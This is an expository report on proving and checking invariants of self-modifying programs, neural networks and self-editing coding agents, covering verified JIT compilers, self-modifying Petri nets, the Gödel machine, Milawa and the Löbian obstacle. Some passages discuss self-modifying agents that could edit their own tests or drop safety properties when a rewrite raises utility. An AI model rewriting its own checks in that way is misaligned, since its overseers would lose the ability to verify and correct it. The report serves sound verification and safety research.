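# Proving and checking invariants of self-modifying programs and neural networks

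## What an invariant is when the system can change itself

A self-modifying system is a program or neural network whose own operation changes the code or weights that determine its later behaviour. An invariant is a statement about a system that is true at the start and stays true after every step, including any step that modifies the system. Programmers have proved invariants of ordinary software since the 1960s. The usual proof assumes the program text is fixed, so its result holds for as long as nobody edits the text. If the system edits itself, the result is no longer guaranteed after the first edit, unless the proof covered that edit or someone checks the property again.

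The literature on invariants of self-modifying systems is thin, or at least hard to find. *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) reports only one little-cited paper from 1995 besides the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A question on the forum LessWrong brought no further references. The search was informal and missed relevant work that uses other terms. For example, *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen) had already proved the correctness of a compiler that produces machine code while the program is running.

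### Instructions, weights and agents

The oldest kind of self-modification overwrites instructions. The Linux kernel contains optional pieces of code, such as debugging messages, that are almost always off. Testing a switch each time the kernel reached such code would slow it slightly, so the compiler instead leaves a no-op at that spot, an instruction that does nothing and takes up five bytes on x86 processors. To turn the option on, the running kernel overwrites the no-op with a jump to the optional code. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Static Keys*, changing the setting is slow, but running past the no-op takes almost no time. A useful invariant is that the five bytes always hold either the whole no-op or the whole jump, never a mixture.

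Neural networks can also change while in use. A language model ordinarily keeps the weights it had when training ended, but the model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) keeps training on the text it is reading, compressing the content of a long document into its weights. Researchers call this test-time training. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on updating weights during deployment.

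A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read, write and run code. That program is itself code, so an agent can edit it too. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the agent edits its own repository while the underlying language models stay frozen. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of self-modification from ordinary coding work. An agent that fixes a bug in a customer's project changes itself only if it keeps something, such as a new tool, a revised control program or different model parameters, and uses it in later work.

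Agents differ in when their edits take effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces a new copy of the agent, which can be tested before anyone relies on it. Gödel Agent, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers, uses monkey patching, which replaces functions in a running program. To allow testing before an edit is adopted, the designer has to build in a pause.

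### Invariants and induction

Textbooks define invariants using transition systems, and UT Austin's *Lecture 3* does so clearly. A state records everything relevant about the system at one moment, and a step leads from one state to the next. A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state, and an invariant is a property that every reachable state has. The same definition applies to a self-modifying system as long as the state includes the code or the weights, because a rewrite is then a step like any other.

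Listing all the reachable states is usually infeasible (for arbitrary programs, determining which states are reachable is undecidable), so people prove invariants by induction. Bradley's *Understanding IC3*, a paper on an automatic verification algorithm, gives the standard names for the two parts of the proof. Initiation means the property holds in every initial state. Consecution means that if the property holds in some state, it also holds after any allowed step from that state. A property that meets both conditions is called an inductive invariant.

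Plenty of true invariants fail consecution. Take a counter $x$ that starts at 0, and a second number $y$ that starts at 1. Each step adds $y$ to $x$ and leaves $y$ alone. The counter runs 0, 1, 2, 3, and "$x$ is never negative" is plainly true. But try to prove it by induction, assuming only that $x \ge 0$ now. The state $x = 0$, $y = -1$ satisfies that assumption, and one step later $x = -1$. The program never reaches this state, but nothing in the assumption rules it out. The remedy is to prove more than one wanted, namely that $x$ and $y$ are both non-negative:

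$$x \ge 0 \;\wedge\; y \ge 0 \;\wedge\; x' = x + y \;\wedge\; y' = y \;\Rightarrow\; x' \ge 0 \;\wedge\; y' \ge 0$$

Here the primes mark the values after the step. This can be proved, and the original claim follows from it. In verification, this technique is called strengthening. According to University of Washington course notes, an invariant has to be self-supporting in the proof, which is a stronger requirement than being true on every actual run. Tools that guess invariants from recorded runs therefore produce only candidates.

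Now suppose a step can also rewrite $y$. This is a minimal case of self-modification, since in machine code the number that an "add" instruction adds may be stored in the instruction itself. If a step can set $y$ to any value, steps no longer always preserve "$y \ge 0$", and the original claim is false. For example, the counter goes from 0 to 1, a step sets $y$ to $-2$, and the next addition takes $x$ to $-1$. No strengthening can make a false claim provable, but we can restrict the rewrites with a guard that rejects any negative $y$. The pair of conditions is then inductive again.

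The guard is also code, so if some step can rewrite it, the argument fails in the same way. Designers therefore put the component that accepts or rejects modifications where those modifications cannot alter it. This report calls that component a protected checker.

Bradley's second example fits self-modifying programs rather well. Two variables, $x$ and $y$, start at 1, and each step replaces both with their sum. Neither "$x \ge 0$" nor "$y \ge 1$" is inductive alone, because each depends on the other, but the two together are. A program that writes its own code can easily have the same mutual dependence, with the data determining what code it writes and the code determining the next data. Someone proving a property of the data may then have to find the matching property of the code at the same time.

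### Weights and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The next layer takes the results as its inputs. The weights and biases, usually just called "weights", determine what the network computes, as code does in a program.

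Training sets them. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\, \nabla L(W)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) explains that, in practice, training programs average the gradient over a small batch of examples, which makes the updates steadier.

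A network with one weight is enough to illustrate an invariant. Suppose the output is $w$ times the input, and the network is trained on a single example with input 1 and target 3, so the loss is $(w - 3)^2$. At $w = 2$ the loss is 1 and the gradient is $-2$. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes $w$ to 2.2 and reduces the loss to 0.64. In general, the step changes $w$ to $0.8w + 0.6$, which is between 0.6 and 3 whenever $w$ is between 0 and 3. So "$w$ lies between 0 and 3" is an inductive invariant of this learner.

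The invariant is fragile because it depends on the learning rate and the range of the data. If the learning rate is raised to 0.6, the step from $w = 2$ overshoots to 3.2. If the rate stays at 0.1 but the target changes to 10, the step from $w = 3$ goes to 4.4. Nobody controls the data when a network trains on whatever text its users supply.

The same problem occurs in full-size models. Tandon and colleagues warn that a gradient step on a single token (a word or piece of a word) can easily lead by chance to gradient explosion, where the gradient grows so large that the step ruins the weights. In their main experiments, they take one step per batch of about a thousand tokens. During use, they update only one type of layer, and only in the last quarter of the network's blocks. They keep the attention, embedding and normalisation layers fixed because updating them made training unstable. Each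 block that changes also has a second, fixed layer to preserve what the model learned before.

One could require several kinds of property to stay true of such a network. A property of the weights might be that the frozen layers hold the same numbers after every step. This property is exact and holds by construction, and anyone can confirm it by comparing two files. A property of the update process concerns how the system gets from one state to the next, for example that every update averages over a full batch. (Strictly, an invariant is about single states, but a process property becomes one if the state includes a record of the last update.) A property of behaviour might be that the model can still answer a question it answered correctly earlier. Such properties concern the model's outputs, usually over more inputs than anyone could try.

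People mostly care about behaviour. Weights are much easier to check, but checking them does not settle how the network behaves. The frozen storage layer is intact after any amount of reading, but the output also depends on the layers that have changed, so the old knowledge may still be stored but not appear in the output. Weights can also change without affecting behaviour. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Using a check on weights to guarantee behaviour therefore requires a further argument that connects the two.

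### Proof, run-time checks and testing before adoption

Every way of establishing an invariant needs a specification, a precise statement of the property to be preserved. Proof is the strongest way because it covers every input and every sequence of steps. If it also covers the modification steps, it applies to versions of the system that do not exist yet. But proof takes effort and is hard to scale. Lüth, Ring and Drechsler write in *Towards a Methodology for Self-Verification* that, for microchips, simulation cannot in practice try all possible inputs, while formal proof aims for complete coverage but can handle only rather small circuits and systems.

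A proof is also about a model of the system. Myreen's description of the x86 processor includes the instruction cache, a fast store for recently fetched instructions. If the description had left out the cache, the proof would not have shown whether the processor runs the newly written code or an old copy. Bukatin lists other ways verification can fail, including mistakes by the people running it, bugs in the proof-checking software and an inconsistency in the logic. An inconsistent logic seems far less likely than a model or specification that leaves out something important.

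A run-time check tests an invariant on the actual state or trace while the system is executing, so it needs no model of the processor or the users. Lüth and colleagues give the example of a controller that turns a lamp on when it gets dark and off after it has been bright for a while. Its configuration consists of two brightness thresholds and a delay. With one more number for the measured brightness and one bit for the lamp, there are $2^{33}$ possible states, which is a lot for a small device to verify. But the configuration rarely changes, so the device can wait for each change and then prove the invariant for the new configuration and every combination of brightness and lamp, which is $2^9$, or 512, states. Their general design protects the verifier by putting it on separate hardware. The lamp is a teaching example and gives little evidence of how far the method scales.

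Lüth and colleagues point out that a running system can access its current state and perhaps the previous one, so it can check statements about those states. A statement about all states needs a proof at design time, and better hardware will not change that. Run-time checks also miss anything the monitor does not record, and they may report a violation only after it has happened.

The usual response to a faulty modification is rollback, which means restoring the state saved before it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats rollback as a requirement for systems that update all their weights while in use, because they may forget earlier skills or collapse. Rollback can't undo effects outside the system, such as an email the faulty version sent.

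Testing a new version before adopting it is meant to catch the fault earlier. Under the rule that Zhou and colleagues give, the candidate replaces the current agent if it passes, and otherwise the current agent stays. If the first version passed a fixed set of tests, and only versions that pass them can be adopted, then by induction "the current version has passed the tests" is an exact invariant, provided that the agent cannot edit the tests or the rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets part of this condition, because the agent cannot change the process that selects which agents to modify.

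The rule does not make "the current version meets the specification" an invariant, because tests check only a sample of cases. A modification can pass its tests without meeting the criterion they check, and adopting it is then a false acceptance. Small chances of false acceptance add up: if each modification independently has a 1% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault after a hundred modifications is about 63%. Bukatin concludes that the risk per modification must continue to fall as the system keeps changing. He also expects many useful invariants to be approximate, meaning here that they hold within a stated tolerance or with a stated probability.

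How much a test can catch depends on where the cases come from. A programmer who writes cases by hand must supply inputs and right answers, and can think of only so many of either. Property-based testing replaces the right answers with a general rule and has a program generate the inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a random generator of probabilities, where nobody can say which number should come out, but it must lie between 0 and 1. When an input breaks the rule, the tool shrinks it to the smallest version that still does, so the programmer has less to look through. The approach suits training programs because nobody knows in advance which weights they should find. It also suits self-editing agents. Suppose an agent rewrites its own function for applying changes to files. Applying a change and then its reverse should give back the original file, and a property-based test can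 check this on thousands of random files before the agent starts using the new function.

Metamorphic testing runs a program on several related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. On a map without one-way streets, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A, so a route planner that gives different lengths must be broken, and a tester can see this without knowing the correct distance. Similarly, a slightly brightened photograph of a stop sign should still get the label "stop sign". Metamorphic testing also works with generated inputs, and the two methods combine easily. Both catch only errors that break a rule someone thought of, and a broken program can still satisfy a rule. For example, a route planner that returns zero for every query always passes the A-to-B test.

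## Machine code that rewrites itself

Programmers often state what a piece of code does with a Hoare triple, an idea that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. The triple consists of a precondition, a command and a postcondition:

$$\{x = 4\}\;\; x := x + 1 \;\;\{x = 5\}$$

A Hoare triple means that if the precondition is true and the command finishes, the postcondition is true afterwards. If the postcondition of one command is the precondition of the next, the two triples combine into one for the whole sequence. An invariant is a condition that serves as both precondition and postcondition, such as "$x \ge 0$" in a loop whose body starts with it true and leaves it true on every pass.

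The two conditions describe the state, meaning the values of the variables. The command between them is text outside the state, so the notation cannot express a command that changes another command. Machine code has no such separation, because instructions are stored in memory as numbers, and an instruction can write a number to any address it has permission to change, including the address of the next instruction.

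Suppose $x$ is 4, address 10 holds an instruction that copies the word at address 20 into address 11, and address 11 holds "add 1 to $x$". If the word at address 20 is the code for "add 2 to $x$", the result is 6, although we would conclude it was 5 if we read the program as fixed text. The triple for "add 1" is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the copy overwrote that instruction before the processor reached it.

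### Putting the code into the conditions

Myreen credits Gerth with the first solution, in 1991, which treated all code as data. Gerth proved the correctness of a few small programs written in an invented assembly language, and questioned whether the approach would scale.

Cai, Shao and Vaynberg took the idea to real instruction sets in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007). Their system, GCAP, extends an existing Hoare logic for assembly language. A program consists of blocks, and several blocks may occupy the same addresses, because they need not all be in memory at once. Each block's precondition includes the requirement that its own instructions are in memory when it starts. In this style, the small program above has three blocks:

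| Block | Starts at | Precondition | True when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 10 | 10 holds the copy instruction, 20 holds "add 2", $x = 4$ | 11 holds "add 2", $x = 4$ |
| Add 1 | 11 | 11 holds "add 1", $x = 4$ | $x = 5$ |
| Add 2 | 11 | 11 holds "add 2", $x = 4$ | $x = 6$ |

We can prove each row separately, as if the code were fixed, but we must also check each transfer of control between blocks. After the copy, the processor continues at address 11, so we must show that the precondition of some block starting there holds. The copy block leaves "add 2" at address 11, which matches the third row, and the final value is 6. The second row is also correct, but this run never uses it.

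This would be unmanageable if every proof had to describe the whole memory. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg therefore built on separation logic, which has a way of saying that two claims concern separate parts of the state, written $p * r$. Its main rule is the frame rule:

$$\{p\}\; c\; \{q\} \;\Rightarrow\; \{p * r\}\; c\; \{q * r\}$$

If $r$ is true of the rest of the memory before $c$ runs, it is still true afterward. $r$ can describe data, such as "address 30 holds the number 7", or code, such as "addresses 50 to 90 hold the printing routine". In the second case, the rule means that earlier proofs about the routine remain valid after a rewrite somewhere else. Only proofs that depend on the rewritten addresses need to be checked again.

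Cai, Shao and Vaynberg checked their work in the proof assistant Coq, which verifies every step of a formal proof. According to Myreen, they verified a long list of small programs in MIPS and 16-bit x86 code. Some of these programs generate code as they run, but none is a full compiler. The theorems establish partial correctness, meaning that a program gives the right result if it finishes, but they don't prove that it finishes. GCAP also leaves out the instruction cache, which Myreen's model includes.

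### A compiler that patches its own output

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program is running. Fast implementations of Java and C# depend on this. Myreen verified two such compilers for a small language with eight instructions, which work on a stack of numbers. The following program in that language computes a greatest common divisor:

- 0: if the top two numbers are equal, jump to 6
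- 1: if the top number is less than the second, jump to 4
- 2: subtract the second number from the top one
- 3: jump to 0
- 4: swap the top two numbers
- 5: jump to 0
- 6: stop

The first compiler translates the whole program before running it. The second translates each part only when the program reaches it, which requires rewriting machine code that has already run.

Suppose the stack holds 4 on top of 6, and the compiler has translated only instruction 0. From there the program can go to instruction 1 or instruction 6, neither of which has machine code yet, so the compiler has placed a five-byte stub at each exit. The stub puts the number of the next instruction in the register ecx and calls the code generator. Since 4 and 6 differ, the processor runs the stub for instruction 1. The generator looks in its table, finds no translation of instruction 1, and writes one into free memory. It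 then overwrites the stub with a five-byte jump to the new code. The next time the program leaves instruction 0 by this exit, it goes directly to instruction 1.

The stub for instruction 6 stays in place while the stack goes from (4, 6) through (6, 4), (2, 4) and (4, 2) to (2, 2). The two numbers are then equal, so the processor runs that stub too, and the generator replaces it. If a program never takes a particular branch, the generator never replaces the stub there, so the finished machine code depends on the input.

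The machine code must keep doing what the original program specifies. Myreen's invariant allows each exit to be either a stub with the right instruction number or a jump to the address that the generator's table lists for that instruction. Similarly, the Linux kernel's five bytes hold either a no-op or a jump.

The invariant also needs some less obvious conditions, such as ecx containing zero between calls to the generator. The stub sets ecx to 1 by exclusive-oring it with 1, because that instruction has a shorter encoding than a plain move, but the result is 1 only if ecx held 0 before. Like "$y \ge 0$" in the counter example, this condition is included only because the induction fails without it.

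Another part of the invariant is that the code generator remains intact in memory. Myreen's generator shares its memory with the code it writes, and the proof shows that no step damages it. Lüth and colleagues instead put their verifier on separate hardware. Myreen's generator never changes itself, unlike Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker.

The central theorem links one step of the source program, from state $s$ to state $t$, to the machine code:

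$$s \to t \;\Rightarrow\; \{\mathrm{inv}(s)\}\; \varnothing\; \{\mathrm{inv}(t)\}$$

Here $\mathrm{inv}(s)$ means that the processor and memory correctly represent $s$. The command in the middle is empty because all the code has moved into the conditions. By induction over the steps, any source program that reaches its stop instruction leaves the correct stack. This is a total correctness result, so it also proves that the machine code finishes.

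After a program rewrites its own code, the instruction cache may still hold the old instructions. In Myreen's model, the cache may reload any set of addresses before any instruction, which is more freedom than a real cache has, and the theorem holds whatever it reloads. Intel's manual advises a jump between writing new code and running it, but is ambiguous about what kind of jump. Myreen assumed as little as possible, that only a jump to an address held in a register clears the cache. Newly written bytes count as data until such a jump makes them safe to execute.

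All this took 12,670 lines in the proof assistant HOL4, of which 4,488 were new and the rest came from earlier projects. The compiler that patches its own output needed 2,550 lines, compared with 1,231 for the simpler one, which translates the whole program before running it. Self-modification therefore roughly doubled the compiler-specific part of the proof for a language of eight instructions. With the simpler compiler, finding the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 took 0.128 seconds, compared with 0.127 for an optimised C program.

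The theorem is about a model of the processor, which Myreen and others tested extensively against real chips but could not prove accurate. It also does not cover the small C program that requests executable memory from the operating system. The theorem guarantees only that the machine code does the same thing as the source program, so any mistake in the source carries over.

Progress since then looks slow. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends a platform for analysing machine code in Rocq, the new name of Coq, to handle programs that alter parts of single instructions. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program but only sketches the proof for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs a program without stopping it.

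### Petri nets whose arrows change

A second line of work took an arithmetic approach, using Petri nets. A Petri net models a process as places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. The marking $m$ lists how many tokens each place holds. In an ordinary net, a transition takes a fixed number of tokens from each of its input places and puts a fixed number into each of its output places. It can fire only if the input places hold enough tokens. The incidence matrix $C$ records how much each transition changes the number of tokens in each place.

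If each place $p$ has a weight $y_p$, the weighted count of tokens in marking $m$ is $y \cdot m$. Firing transition $t$ adds column $C_t$ to the marking, so the weighted count changes by $y \cdot C_t$. If $y \cdot C = 0$, no firing changes the weighted count. For example, suppose a transition takes two tokens from place A and puts one in place B. With weights 1 and 2, the change is $-2 + 2 = 0$, so $A + 2B$ is constant. From $(6, 0)$ the net goes to $(4, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 3)$, and the weighted count stays at 6.

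One finds such weights by solving a set of linear equations, without running the net. *Unbounded product-form Petri nets* (2017) points out, for its own class of nets, that invariants of this kind do not fully determine which markings are reachable, because they ignore whether a transition has enough tokens to fire. In the example too, a net that starts at $(0, 3)$ cannot move, so it never reaches $(6, 0)$, although both markings have the same count.

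Valk (1978), in *Self-modifying nets, a natural extension of Petri nets*, let the number of tokens that a transition moves depend on the marking. The tokens then do two jobs, as data and as part of the rule for the next step. The incidence matrix becomes $C(m)$, and a weighting is safe only if

$$y \cdot C(m) = 0 \quad \text{for every reachable } m.$$

Two nets each start with 6 tokens in A and 1 in B. In both, the transition takes as many tokens from A as B currently holds. In the first net it puts that same number into B, and in the second it always puts one token into B.

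| Firings | First net (A, B) | A + B | Second net (A, B) | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 1) | 7 | (6, 1) | 7 |
| 1 | (5, 2) | 7 | (5, 2) | 7 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 7 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| 3 | cannot fire | – | (0, 4) | 4 |

If B holds $b$ tokens, the change in the first net is $(-b, +b)$. Equal weights cancel it for every $b$, so the total is an invariant. In the second net, the change is $(-b, +1)$. Equal weights cancel this only when $b = 1$, and no other fixed weights cancel it for more than one value of $b$, except zero weights, which give only a trivial invariant. Testing only the first firing would not distinguish the two nets.

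The second net does have an invariant, but it is nonlinear, so solving linear equations for $y$ will not find it. The quantity $A + B(B-1)/2$ equals 6 in all four rows. A transition raises $B$ by one, which raises the second term by $b$, the number of tokens that A loses.

The condition is also harder to check because it applies only to reachable markings. Suppose the net has a third place, K, and a transition takes as many tokens from A as K holds and puts one into B. The total $A + B$ is constant only if K holds exactly one token. If K starts with one token and no transition touches it, K always holds one, but we have to prove this before we can prove that $A + B$ is constant. Showing that $y \cdot C(m) = 0$ for every conceivable marking, as in the first net, is simpler but would miss this invariant.

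*S- and T-invariants in cyber net systems* (Yuan, 1995), the little-cited paper that Bukatin found, proposes a way to define and verify two kinds of invariant for self-modifying nets, also called cyber nets. S-invariants, like the weighted counts above, are about places. T-invariants are about transitions and, in an ordinary net, are sets of firing counts that return the net to its starting marking. Yuan attributes the long neglect of self-modifying nets to their non-linearity, which rules out the usual Petri-net methods.

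T-invariants need a new definition here because the number of firings needed to return the net to its starting marking can depend on that marking, so a fixed list of firing counts no longer describes a cycle. For example, the first net could have a second transition that moves one token from B back to A. Starting from $(6, 1)$, firing the first transition and then the second returns the net to $(6, 1)$. Starting from $(5, 2)$, the first transition leads to $(3, 4)$, and the second must fire twice to return the net to $(5, 2)$.

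Yuan compares the invariants of cyber nets to the loop invariants of ordinary programs. Valk had made a similar comparison with program invariants a year earlier in *Extending S-invariants for Coloured and Selfmodifying Nets* (1994). He extended linear invariants to sums of non-linear functions for coloured nets, whose tokens carry values, provided that a transition empties the places concerned. He also restated the invariant theorem for self-modifying nets. Ciardo arranged such nets in a hierarchy by the kinds of expression that can set the number of tokens moved, in *Petri Nets with Marking-Dependent Arc Cardinality* (1994).

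### What a trained network would need

A neural network is also a program with exact semantics, so imprecise semantics is not the main obstacle to proving its invariants. For example, we can write the one-weight learner's invariant as a Hoare triple for the gradient step, with $0 \le w \le 3$ as both precondition and postcondition.

Deciding what to prove is a harder problem. Myreen defined the correct behaviour of every source program in about a dozen short rules, and the machine code had to agree with them. Nobody has a comparable definition of a correct answer to any question a language model might be asked. One can specify a narrower property, such as a range that the outputs must stay in, but then the theorem covers only that property.

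The frame rule also helps much less with neural networks. When the code generator replaces a stub, it changes five bytes of existing code, and the proofs about everything else still apply. A gradient step typically changes a large share of the weights in every layer being trained, and each output depends on most of them. The frozen layers in Tandon and colleagues' model form a frame, but it protects only statements about those layers' contents, not about the model's answers.

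Gradient updates also vary far more than the rewrites in Myreen's compiler, where each exit has two allowed forms and a verified generator chooses between them. The new weights after a gradient step depend on the training data, so a proof made in advance has to cover every text that a user might supply. Otherwise the system has to check each update when it arrives, using a check that takes little enough compute to run that often.

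Neural networks may be easier to reason about than machine code in one respect. Changing a single byte of code can turn an addition into a jump, whereas a small enough change in an ordinary network's weights changes its output on a given input only slightly. Bukatin conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when changes are gradual and continuous, partly because a small difference from the current version is easier to reason about than an arbitrary new version. That would favour proofs that cover a range of weights and allow some tolerance in the outputs. Obtaining bounds tight enough to be useful is hard, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

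## Systems that must prove a rewrite before making it

Myreen could prove the compiler correct before it ran because the compiler makes only one kind of rewrite. If a system may replace any part of its program with anything, nobody can list the possible rewrites in advance, but a designer can still require the system to prove each rewrite acceptable before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003, but it is a theoretical design and very hard to implement. Milawa, a working theorem prover that Jared Davis wrote for his doctorate at UT Austin, allows a much narrower kind of rewrite.

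### The Gödel machine

The machine receives rewards from its environment, and its utility is the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes initial software with two parts that share the hardware. A problem solver acts on the environment, while a proof searcher looks for proofs about the machine itself.

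The searcher starts from axioms that define utility and describe the hardware, rewards, environment and the machine's initial state. It runs small programs that build proofs by fetching axioms, applying inference rules and turning facts about the machine's current state into theorems. Shorter programs get more running time. Schmidhuber proved this search optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If a program of $l$ bits gets a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the time, a 100-bit program runs about $10^{30}$ times slower than it would alone.

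Each candidate rewrite is a program, the switchprog, that would carry out the change. The machine runs it at a time $t_1$ only if the searcher has proved what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 1),\, \text{Env}(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 0),\, \text{Env}(t_1)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the utility, $s$ is the machine's state and Env is the state of the environment. The two sides differ in a single bit, which is 1 if the machine hands control to the switchprog and 0 if it continues as before. A checking instruction verifies the proof, confirms that $t_1$ is still in the future, and sets the bit to 1. The switchprog can then rewrite everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms, except the clock and the incoming data.

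If the machine carries on as before, its searcher keeps running and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one point every ten steps. One rewrite would double that rate, for a total of 200 points, but would delete the searcher to save time. If the machine carried on instead, after 100 steps the searcher would find a rewrite that earns a point every two steps, for a total of 10 + 450 = 460 points. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, because making that rewrite would earn fewer points than carrying on.

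The optimality theorem is based on this comparison. Since the right-hand side covers everything the searcher might do later, a rewrite with a proved target theorem is better than waiting for any alternative. The theorem assumes that the utility can be expressed formally and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency seems too weak to me for the conclusion people usually want, because consistent axioms can still be false. If they describe the hardware incorrectly, the machine could prove a target theorem for a rewrite that reduces its actual reward. The theorem also does not guarantee that the searcher will ever find a proof.

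The design doesn't preserve any particular safety property either. The system will drop a property if it proves that a rewrite without it raises the utility. Even the rule "prove before rewriting" may not last, because the new program need not contain a proof searcher. Later systems that borrowed the name mostly replaced proof with other checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on benchmark scores, and other projects use statistical tests.

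### Milawa

A theorem prover is sound if it accepts only theorems. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) asked whether anyone could establish in advance that a useful prover is sound. A small proof checker is easy to inspect, but its proofs are very long because it accepts only tiny steps. Powerful shortcuts make a prover more convenient, but they also make it a large program that is harder to trust. Davis's prover, Milawa, starts with a small checker and replaces it with more powerful ones.

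*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes Milawa's core, or kernel, as 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines are the original proof checker. A proof is a tree of steps, each of which gives a formula and the rule that justifies it, and the checker confirms that every step follows its rule. The rest of the kernel is a loop that handles four commands. Two define functions, one submits a theorem with its proof, and the fourth, `switch`, replaces the proof checker.

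Here is an example of a shortcut. Suppose we have proved "A or B" and want "B or A". The original checker has no rule for swapping the two sides, so the proof needs an extra line:

1. "A or B" (already proved)
2. "not A or A" (a basic rule)
3. "B or A" (from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule, which combines "A or B" and "not A or C" into "B or C", with A in place of C)

A more powerful checker could accept the swap in one step. This is safe if anyone could expand that step into the three lines above. Davis therefore wrote a function that takes any proof of "A or B" and returns a full proof of "B or A", and proved that it always succeeds. With that theorem proved, the new checker never has to run the function. This saves much more work for complicated shortcuts such as automatic simplification, which can replace a huge number of basic steps.

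Before the kernel accepts a new checker, the user must have proved a formula called the fidelity claim:

$$\text{new}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists p:\; \text{original}(p) \,\wedge\, \text{conclusion}(p) = \text{conclusion}(x)$$

In words, the claim is that if the new checker accepts $x$ as a proof of some formula, then the original checker would accept some proof $p$ of the same formula. Both checkers also take the current axioms, theorems and function names as inputs, and the claim covers all possible values of these. The current checker has to accept the proof of this claim, but the claim always refers to the original checker, however many times the checker has been replaced.

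Milawa has eleven levels, with the original checker as Level 1. Level 2 adds shortcuts for "and", "or" and "not", Level 10 adds conditional rewriting, and Level 11 can apply whole sequences of proof-finding tactics as a single step. Davis had hoped to verify the tactics directly with Level 1 proofs, but these were overwhelmingly large. The levels made the task feasible because each new checker allowed a shorter proof for the next.

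We can state Milawa's guarantee as the inductive invariant that every formula the current checker accepts has a Level 1 proof. This is trivially true at the start. If it is true of the current checker, and that checker accepts a proof of the fidelity claim for a new one, then the fidelity claim has a Level 1 proof. Provided that everything with a Level 1 proof is true, the fidelity claim is true, so the invariant also holds for the new checker.

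Milawa relies on everything with a Level 1 proof being true, but does not establish this itself. Davis and Myreen proved it outside Milawa, using the proof assistant HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that the machine code runs the source code correctly. For the last part they needed a Lisp system they could verify, so they used Jitawa, which they had written for this purpose. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and includes a just-in-time compiler. Together, these results show that the kernel, running on Jitawa, will prove only true statements, no matter how anyone uses `switch`.

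`switch` also has to connect the logic to the running program. The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a Lisp function with the same name. If the user could redefine that Lisp function after proving the claim, the proof might not apply to the code being run. The kernel therefore creates the Lisp function from the same definition and doesn't let anyone redefine its own functions.

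Like the theorem about Myreen's compiler, the combined theorem relies on a model of the processor and does not cover a small C program, here of 200 lines. It also does not guarantee that a new checker will be useful. A checker that rejects every proof satisfies the fidelity claim because it never accepts anything, so Milawa could soundly switch to it and then be unable to prove any new theorems.

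### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Milawa needs outside help to establish that its proofs are true, and this is not an accident of its design. Suppose $T$ is a set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Arithmetic can express this statement by coding proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

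The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove the seemingly harmless statement "if $\varphi$ has a proof in $T$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$.

One short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result that no consistent axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ but does not prove $\varphi$. Then $T$ together with "not $\varphi$" is consistent. This enlarged system proves "not $\varphi$", so it also proves "not $\Box\varphi$", meaning that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. That is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, so the system proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

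Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents in 2013 and called the resulting problem the Löbian obstacle. Imagine an agent that takes an action only after proving from $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. For every action $b$, the agent knows that

$$\text{successor does } b \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{safe}(b)$$

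but it wants to prove that

$$\text{successor does } b \;\rightarrow\; \text{safe}(b).$$

The agent could get from $\Box\,\text{safe}(b)$ to $\text{safe}(b)$ if $T$ proved $\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{safe}(b)$ for every $b$, but by Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove $\text{safe}(b)$ for every $b$. Suppose the actions are settings of a valve and opening it fully would burst a pipe. The agent could then prove from its axioms that opening the valve fully is safe, which is false.

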